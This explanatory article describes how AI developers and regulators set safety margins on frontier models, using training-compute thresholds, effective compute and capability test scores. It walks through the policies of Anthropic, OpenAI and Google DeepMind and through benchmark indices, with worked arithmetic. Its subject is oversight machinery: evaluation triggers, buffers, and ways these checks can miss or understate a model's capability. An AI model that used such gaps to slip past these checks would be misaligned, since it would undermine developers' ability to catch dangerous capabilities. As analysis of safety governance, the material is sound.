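# Setting AI safety margins by training compute or by measured capability

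## What a safety margin is and the two ways to measure it

In AI development, a safety margin is the gap a developer or regulator deliberately leaves between the point at which it must act on a model and the point at which the model would become dangerous. Acting may mean running tests, notifying a government or adding safeguards. Safety margins apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. The main worry is that a future model could help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, or could carry out AI research with little human oversight. A margin can be measured by what goes into a model, mainly the amount of computation used to train it, or by the model's capability, meaning how well it does on tests of dangerous skills.

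In AI, a safety margin is the gap between a danger threshold and an earlier trigger. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. The trigger is the measurable point at which a developer or regulator must test, report or add safeguards. A passenger lift has a similar margin, because engineers set its overload alarm to sound far below the load at which its cables would snap.

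The comparison makes AI safety margins look easier to measure than they are. Engineers can load a sample cable until it breaks and measure the breaking load in kilograms. Nobody can safely run the equivalent trial for a biological weapon, and capability has no agreed unit. The danger threshold also moves because it is defined relative to existing safeguards. It rises when safeguards improve and falls when someone discovers a new way around them.

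### The if-then commitment

Margins of this kind are part of a wider scheme, the if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model can do X must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these requirements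 should neither release the model nor keep it.

The scheme goes back to METR's September 2023 proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. As METR describes it, a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections. It lists the observations that would show that this limit is near or has been passed, the protections the developer needs, and the procedures for catching early warning signs. It also commits the developer to pause if dangerous capabilities exceed what the protections can handle, and provides for outside scrutiny. METR used "scaling" to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as bigger training runs, so the proposal was not simply a cap on computation.

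Part of the attraction was political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can agree to the same conditional promise. Its more demanding half takes effect only if tests find the capability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first policy of this type in the same month and has revised it repeatedly. Version 3.4 has been in force since July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

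An if-then commitment specifies what must happen once a model has the dangerous capability. It has no margin until testing adds one. In the weapons example, the decisive experiment would be to give novices a laboratory and a model and see whether they could make and release the weapon. No one should run that experiment, so testers use strictly easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails the easier task would very probably fail the harder one. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it leaves the developer without evidence of safety, and a cautious policy would then require the safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment calls the resulting gap a "buffer". Confusingly, it uses "tripwire" for the dangerous capability itself, which is the danger threshold rather than the trigger.

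### How a model is made, and how to count the computation

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training uses data to adjust them. The longest-established stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Given a passage from an enormous collection of documents and code, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true continuation more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of using the intelligence that this simple process produces.

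Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after that. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), says reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific review of that name.

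A model's capability can also grow after training ends. Developers can connect the model to a web browser or a programming environment, write software that guides it through a long task step by step, or let it use more computation to work through a problem before answering. These changes leave the model's parameters as they were, but they can let it complete tasks that it fails on its own. A test result therefore reflects what the model can do with the tools, software and computation that the testers gave it.

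Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. Training compute measures total operations, not speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

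For a standard language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N should count only the active ones.

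Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. Doing this in a week would require about 32,000 A100 chips at their full rated speed, and more in practice because chips seldom run that fast. The total is somewhat below the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 at no more than 10^26 FLOP.

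People disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining. They found that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Many downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would make a running total tedious to keep. The preamble of the EU's act instead counts everything that enhances the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure also covers post-training. The argument for leaving out post-training rests largely on its small share of compute, so it weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

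Compute is relevant to safety because of scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute rises, a model's average error in predicting unseen text, called pretraining loss, falls along a smooth curve. The curve is regular enough that a developer can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. It also flattens, so each further reduction in loss requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount, which is why people in the field talk about compute in factors of ten.

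A scaling law relates training compute to prediction error (loss), but it doesn't show how much compute a model needs before it can guide a novice through a laboratory protocol. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they consider compute a very crude proxy for risk.

### What the margin has to cover

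A margin has three jobs, whatever its unit.

A safety margin must cover growth between tests. A full round of testing is slow and expensive, so developers run one only at intervals. A model that was comfortably safe at one test may have a much stronger successor by the next. In the data that Heim and Koessler used, which ran to the end of 2023, the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, or doubled about every six months.

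A safety margin must cover capability that the test missed. A model that seems to lack a skill may show it with different prompting, different fine-tuning or more tools. The Carnegie Endowment recommends giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best possible performance out of a model, but still concludes that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability. A test can also overstate a model's capability if the model has memorised answers to similar problems. This error costs money and causes delay, but it does not use up the margin.

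The margin must also cover the time needed to test and install safeguards. Laboratory studies with human participants take months, and defences against theft by a well-equipped attacker take longer. Some protections do not yet exist. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved. A developer can shorten this part of the margin by promising to stop training as soon as the model reaches the trigger, since capability then grows less while safeguards are tested and installed. But a pause does little to protect the existing model, whose weights someone might steal in the meantime.

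The three have to be combined, because they can all go wrong at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer tests every six months while its training compute grows fourfold a year, that its tests miss capability worth a threefold increase in compute, and that safeguards take three months to install. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after one test and the developer doesn't notice until the next. By then compute has doubled, and it grows by another factor of about 1.4 while the safeguards are installed. The whole margin is 2 × 3 × 1.4, or roughly 8.5, so the trigger would have to be set at less than an eighth of the compute at which danger begins. This calculation assumes that capability climbs steadily with compute and that somebody knows where danger begins, and both assumptions are disputable.

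A margin can also be too wide, because a trigger set too low imposes expensive safeguards on harmless models and weakens the political bargain behind if-then commitments. In 2023, METR doubted whether the young science of evaluation could produce tests that reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms.

### Inputs or outputs

The main advantage of measuring inputs is that a developer can do it before training starts. Large training runs have to be planned in detail, so the developer can estimate the compute in advance and put strong security in place before there is a model to steal. Counting compute also costs little, and outsiders can check the count, because the companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler add that a developer using the same methods cannot cut its compute to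 escape a rule without getting a weaker model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high limit exempts small firms.

They therefore propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. They point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological assessments first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and proceed to a thorough study only if it does.

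A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a risky domain such as biology, hacking or AI research, so it measures the ability that people fear more directly than training compute does. Capability thresholds had become the most common kind in company frameworks by early 2025, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief describes them as a compromise between compute thresholds, which are simpler to measure but further from the harm, and limits on risk itself, which are more direct but harder to set. Aviation regulators can set an accepted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and well-understood failures to work from, which AI developers lack.

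Despite that closeness, a capability score comes late, because no one can test a model until at least part of it has been trained, and by then the weights exist. Scores are also easier to manipulate than compute, since a developer may be able to shift its result on a particular test without much changing what the model can do. A pass-or-fail test has the further problem that it shows which side of a line a model is on but not how far it is from the line. METR (2024) therefore asked for continuous, evenly spaced measures of dangerous capability, so that a developer can state its safety buffer in units of the measure and forecast when a model will use it up.

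Some measures fall between the two kinds. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed as a shared measure for AI companies, is a property of the trained model, but developers can forecast it from compute. Effective compute is still a measure of input, but it adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. It is the amount of compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match the model's performance. Some of the first company rules to set a numerical margin used effective compute.

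## Margins measured in effective compute

Three AI companies tied testing to increases in effective compute in their first safety policies. Anthropic set the increase at 4x in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set it at 2x that December, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind released in May 2024, set it at 6x. A rule based on raw training compute would have been simpler, but it would not trigger a test when a better training method produced a more capable model from the same number of operations.

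### Calculating effective compute

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic planned to track it with a measure such as loss on a test set. The policy gave no formula for effective compute, but scaling laws provide one.

The developer first chooses a baseline, which is one fixed recipe of model design, training method and data. It trains a series of models by that recipe, each with more compute than the last, and measures their loss on a set of text that none of them saw in training. Then it fits a curve to the results. The usual shape is

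L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that come out of the fit. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text every time. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can shrink.

Next, the developer measures the new model's loss on the same text and subtracts E. Finally, it finds the point on the baseline curve with the same reducible loss and reads off the compute there. That is the new model's effective compute. To compare the new model with an older one that lies on the curve, the exponent is enough:

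K = (R_old ÷ R_new)^(1/α)

R is reducible loss, and K is the multiple by which effective compute has grown.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. On the baseline curve, doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4 percent. A developer trains a new model with twice its predecessor's compute, and the reducible loss falls by 6.7 percent, to 0.933 of its old value. Raising 1 ÷ 0.933 to the power of 1 ÷ α, or 20, gives 4. The baseline recipe would have needed four times the predecessor's compute to match this loss, so the new model counts as 4x. A factor of two came from the extra compute, and the other factor of two came from better algorithms and data. If the loss had fallen by only 3.4 percent, the model would have counted as 2x, all of it from the extra compute.

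These margins correspond to small changes in loss. On the same curve, a 2x increase in effective compute lowers reducible loss by 3.4 percent, a 4x increase by 6.7 percent and a 6x increase by 8.6 percent. Because the ratio of the two reducible losses is raised to the power of 20, an error of 1 percent in that ratio shifts the estimate of effective compute by about 20 percent.

### An input read off an output

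Effective compute is therefore a hybrid. Developers express it as a multiple of compute, which is an input, but derive it from the model's loss, which is an output. They can easily measure loss throughout pretraining, so they can track effective compute as it rises and stop at a chosen point. But effective compute lacks two of the main advantages of counting operations, because developers can only forecast it before training starts, and outsiders cannot check it without the model's loss, the test text and the baseline curve.

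The figure also depends on which text the developer uses to measure loss. For example, a new model trained on much more computer code than its predecessor might have 10 percent lower reducible loss on code and 5 percent lower reducible loss on general prose. If α is 0.05 for both kinds of text, the model counts as 8.2x on code and 2.8x on prose, so a 4x rule would require a test only if the developer used code. If the developer averages the two, the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the average fall is 7.5 percent and the model counts as about 4.8x, so it needs a test. If code gets a quarter of the weight, the fall is 6.25 percent and the model counts as 3.6x, so it doesn't.

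The choice of baseline matters as much. If the baseline recipe had an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the 6.7 percent fall in the earlier example would count as 5.7x, and with an exponent of 0.06 it would count as 3.2x. The developer may also have to extend the curve well beyond the models it has trained with the old recipe, since few companies would spend a leading model's budget on an outdated method. The effect of small errors in the fitted exponent grows as the curve extends.

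A developer in a hurry to release a model could reach a conveniently low effective compute figure through choices that are each defensible. The figure depends on the test text, the weights and the baseline, so a rule based on it would be firmer if the developer fixed all three in advance.

### Intervals and buffers

A multiple of effective compute can describe either an evaluation interval or a buffer. An evaluation interval is measured forward from the last model tested and determines when the next test is due, while a buffer is measured back from the danger threshold and determines how early a test should trigger a warning. The two are easy to confuse, particularly since Anthropic's first policy contained both.

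In that policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through training. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Separately from these intervals, it designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of capability it was worried about, and wrote that it had "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x".

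Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue while testers worked. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. A 6x buffer puts the trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units is just below the trigger, and its next test is due at four times that amount, or 39.6. At that point, its effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous.

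The arithmetic is sound, but applying it requires knowing where 60 is, and Anthropic had no way to find out. Its provisional test for autonomous abilities was a set of five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks would trigger the alarm. Anthropic described the 50 percent mark as a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation to show that a model at that mark was a factor of six away from danger, rather than two or twenty.

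If a test raised an alarm before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study whether the test had been too cautious, meaning the buffer was actually greater than 6x. If so, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. That decision also depended on locating a danger threshold that no model had yet reached.

OpenAI used effective compute to decide when to run evaluations but not to set a safety buffer, and it did not define the term. It committed to running evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had grown by more than 2x or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Effective compute should already count better algorithms, so listing breakthroughs separately is partly redundant, but it is a useful precaution if a breakthrough improves a model in ways the chosen measure misses.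 OpenAI relied on forecasting for its lead time. For example, it would harden security before a model reached its "high" risk level if it expected the model to get there.

Google used 6x for both the testing interval and the safety margin. It was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google said in a footnote that it would design early-warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level, its term for a danger threshold. With danger again at 60 units and the alarm at 10, a model that does not trigger the alarm at 9.9 is next due for a test at 59.4. That leaves almost no room for the time the test itself takes, although the wording allowed Google to add some by setting the alarm earlier.

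Google roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the formula for training compute. If a developer increases parameters and data by the same factor, a 6x increase in compute multiplies each by the square root of six, or about 2.4. With better algorithms, a model could gain 6x in effective compute with less growth in parameters and data.

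| Policy | Interval between tests | Calendar rule | Buffer below danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Every three months | 6x, as an aim |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | No fixed period | No figure |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x, as an aim | Every three months of fine-tuning | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |

Reports of these rules often blurred the distinction between effective and raw compute. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, wrote that the company would test again whenever the computing power used in training increased sixfold, which describes raw compute. A model trained with twice the operations and with algorithms three times as efficient would require a test under Google's rule, but not under the rule as reported. Anthropic's own *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024)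 similarly described the company's practice as testing models that had reached "4x the compute" of the last one tested, without the word "effective". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Google's document correctly and listed the 6x buffer and the 6x interval as separate items.

The numbers alone don't show which companies were more cautious. OpenAI, for example, had the shortest interval but stated no buffer. Even the intervals are hard to compare, because each company could use its own test text and baseline, so 4x by one company's method might be 6x by another's.

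### Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024 and amended it twice the following spring. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, used effective compute in more ways than any of the three early policies.

Testing had two stages. Anthropic first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. If it was not, Anthropic did not need to test further. A model was notably more capable if it performed much better on automated tests in risky domains, which the policy defined as an increase of 4x or more in effective compute. It also qualified if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out capability had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order full testing in other cases. Ideally, Anthropic would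 finish full testing and decide on safeguards within about a month after a model reached the trigger.

The 4x trigger is the clearest example of the hybrid, since its heading refers to performance on tests but its number is in units of compute. Anthropic now defined a K-fold increase as an improvement in a pretrained model equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. During pretraining, it intended to track this improvement on a weighted mixture of datasets relevant to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science. As the earlier example shows, such datasets are a better choice than general prose, though the policy did not specify the weights. In a footnote, Anthropic called the matter "an open research question" and warned that it might replace effective compute with another metric.

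The new definition covered only the pretrained model. Anthropic used calendar time for everything after pretraining because it had no metric for estimating the effect of fine-tuning, better prompts or the software that guides a model through a task. Loss on ordinary text measures these improvements poorly because fine-tuning trains a model to answer questions and complete tasks rather than to continue documents, and better prompts leave its parameters unchanged.

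The 4x figure Anthropic used to decide whether to test a model excluded gains from post-training, which another part of the same policy informally estimated at 3x a year. That part defined a danger threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, so it needed a normal rate of growth in effective compute. Anthropic put this rate at about 35x a year by multiplying three estimates: 4.2x from more training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and the 3x from post-training. Two years of normal progress in one year would be 35 squared, which it rounded to 1,000x.

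If post-training adds a factor of three a year, then six months of it adds a factor of about 1.7. A new model could stay just below both triggers, with nearly 4x from pretraining and nearly six months of later improvements, and be almost 7x ahead of the last model tested. The original three-month rule would have kept the total to about 5.3x, inside the old 6x buffer. Anthropic had lengthened the period in October 2024 because the shorter one led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods.

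Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision, writing that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer a model should have. A buffer in effective compute is harder to apply than an interval, which only requires a developer to compare two models that both exist at least in part. To apply a buffer, the developer must know how much compute a future, dangerous model would represent. Anthropic replaced the fixed 6x buffer with a margin based on judgment. Its staff had to make a convincing case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and to forecast informally how much further training and better techniques would improve its results before the next full round.

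If testing showed that a model was just below a threshold, the policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the default 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. This addresses a weakness of fixed intervals, since fourfold growth that is harmless far below a threshold is too risky close to it. But the policy left the decision to the officer and gave no formula for how far to shorten the interval.

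The last multiple, 1x, applied when Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than was in place. Anthropic promised that, until the security was ready, it would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more of the first model's effective compute. For example, if a finished model, A, required stronger protection against theft, Anthropic could continue to pretrain a new model, B, until B matched A's effective compute. It would then pause until the security was ready and it had established that the security was sufficient for B.

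This limit leaves no buffer. Because A had already reached the threshold, or come too close for Anthropic to rule it out, a new model could approach the same level before training stopped. The comparison also relied on pretraining, so if Anthropic had improved its post-training since it made A, B might be more capable than A even though the two were level at 1x.

### What the later policies kept

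Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no 4x trigger, six-month rule or 1x pause. The company publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule and adds a separate analysis when, for instance, it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy does not define "significantly" with a number. Anthropic made these changes when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. It gave the general explanation that AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify in detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic does not specifically discuss the removal of the 4x trigger in the policy's changelog.

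Version 3.4 still uses effective compute, but only in an example. One of its thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, partly caused by AI doing the research. To explain doubling, Anthropic describes a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a 9x "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would fit two years of such growth into one, for something like 81x (9 × 9). The threshold itself refers to progress in overall capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has been difficult to make measurable.

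OpenAI had dropped its multiple earlier. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains no 2x rule, and its twelve-item change log does not mention the removal. The framework instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. These include every leading model that OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The company tests a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A test in the middle of training now depends on someone judging that it is warranted, whereas the 2023 rule required one whenever effective compute doubled.

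Changes in how developers improve models probably explain much of this. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning, the ability of newer models to work through a problem before answering, could produce capabilities with less training than before. It added that it could improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". A trigger tied to pretraining loss could fail to activate during a series of such improvements. OpenAI responded by automating more of its tests so that it could run them on each significant release.

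Google's 6x figure comes from version 1.0 of its framework and does not indicate its present schedule. Version 2.0, issued in February 2025, still required tests of how close a model was to a critical capability level. The framework had reached version 3.0 by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' published policies. Version 3.0 still defined those levels as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds of some kind, and METR found that most of the companies relied less on quantitative benchmarks than xAI and Magic did.

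## Margins measured in capability test scores

A developer that measures its safety margin in test scores uses the easier tasks described earlier. It writes down what a dangerous model could do, chooses a task that any such model could already do, and makes success at that task the trigger.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the common ways of gathering this evidence. The easiest is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, for example, the developer can usually stop testing. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts believe most attackers lack, such as carrying out a laboratory protocol. In a threat simulation, novices work through a harmless imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers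 compare how often each group succeeds.

A margin built on an easier task is usually a form of bottleneck assessment, so it depends on the experts having chosen a skill that attackers need. If an attacker could hire a technician to do the laboratory work, showing that a model cannot teach that work would provide little assurance of safety.

### Anthropic's software checkpoint

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, set two danger thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The upper one was the dramatic acceleration of AI progress described earlier. Testing for either directly would be slow, since a researcher's job includes working on projects for weeks or months and choosing which ones are worth doing.

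Anthropic therefore tested for an easier "checkpoint", the ability to complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. Its 2023 test of autonomous abilities had used the same range of hours. As long as a model had not reached the checkpoint, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out. If a model did reach it, which would not mean that the model was dangerous, Anthropic would begin testing for the full thresholds and publish an update. It also aimed to have stronger protection against theft in place or nearly in place by then.

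The choice of task is sensible, because a model that cannot finish an eight-hour programming task cannot do a programmer-researcher's job. The margin is the difference between that task and the job, but the checkpoint doesn't show how quickly models will cover it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could do the job once it could complete tasks that take a working month, or 160 hours. That is 20 times as long, or a little over four doublings. The margin would last about 22 months if the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, and about 13 months if it doubles every three.

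To clear a model, Anthropic had to show that the model failed the test because it lacked the ability, rather than because the test was faulty, and that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out more capability. Anthropic added a margin for later modification by customers or thieves, but acknowledged that the effect of such changes was very difficult to estimate. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it promised to act as though the model had crossed it.

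### Early warnings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI defines two levels of danger in each domain, High and Critical, and the lower level serves as a warning of the upper. According to METR, a High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, so the safeguards must be in place during development too.

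According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. In August 2026 it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability. The next month it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the new safeguards included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. The High rating had served as a warning, but it did not measure how far a High model was from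 Critical.

Google DeepMind's method is closer to Anthropic's checkpoint. Under version 3.1 of its framework, issued in April 2026, Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It can draw on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model sets it off, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, which usually includes safeguards.

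Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary of Google's document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports the same result for an earlier Google model. An alert can therefore stay on from one model to the next while capability grows.

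If Google decides that a model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold to keep the "safety buffer" appropriate, which avoids repeated false alarms. The size of the buffer therefore depends on Google's own judgment of that distance. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

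### Why a gap in score is not a distance

A safety margin measured in test points is hard to interpret, because a point near the bottom of a test may represent a very different gain in ability from a point near the top, and the practical importance of a point depends on the task. If a developer believes that danger begins at a score of 80 percent on some test and sets its trigger at 60 percent, the 20-point gap does not by itself show how large the difference in ability is.

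A score of 2 percent on a hacking test could be more worrying than a score of 50 percent on a biology test. An attacker trying to break into a computer network can run a model many times and keep whatever works. If each independent attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. A novice following laboratory advice cannot repeat the work as easily, and may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

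Tests also stop being informative as models improve. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. A perfect score shows only that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a developer needs an upper limit on that ability to argue that the model is safe.

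noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking skill. Astra scored 100 percent on the original and 39 percent on a version from June to August 2026. The first score alone does not show how much room for improvement remained. The lower score could mean that the newer tasks are harder, or that some of the older ones were in Astra's training data.

Even a test that never saturated would need to be calibrated against real harm, and nobody has data linking models' test scores to catastrophes. Anthropic's early 6x buffer had this problem. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

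### What a capability index repairs

One response to saturation is to combine many tests into a capability index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which in words is

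expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and e is the constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. As ability rises further, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100 percent. The slope determines how steep the curve is.

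Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The same ten-point rise in ability adds 20 percentage points to a score on WeirdML and 47 to a score on ARC-AGI. A developer that used raw scores could therefore make a margin look more than twice as wide by choosing ARC-AGI over WeirdML.

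Nobody observes ability, difficulty or slope directly, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model that took only an old test can be compared with one that took only a newer test as long as other models took both, because their results link the two. This lets harder tests extend the scale when a test saturates.

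On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If that rate continued, a margin of 0.55 units would last about a year. The scale is close to the kind of measure that METR asked for in 2024, though it measures general rather than dangerous capability.

But the formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling those values and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, and GPT-5 scored about 2.6 on their scale. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These choices are harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a legal limit would have to specify them. It would also have to specify the data, because a model's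 score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models, according to its *FAQ*.

Reducing a model to a single number is a more serious problem for safety. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly for virology could therefore fall below a general limit while exceeding the danger threshold in biology. The post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to score each model on four abilities instead of one, but a developer would then need a margin for each.

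The index is also least reliable for the hardest tasks, which matter most to a safety margin. When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, it is hard to estimate how much more capable a model must be to do well on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If a developer used such a benchmark to mark a dangerous level of capability, the safety margin would look wider than it was.

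### Lewis's objection

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but showing how much better would require an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same difference, as each degree Celsius does for temperature.

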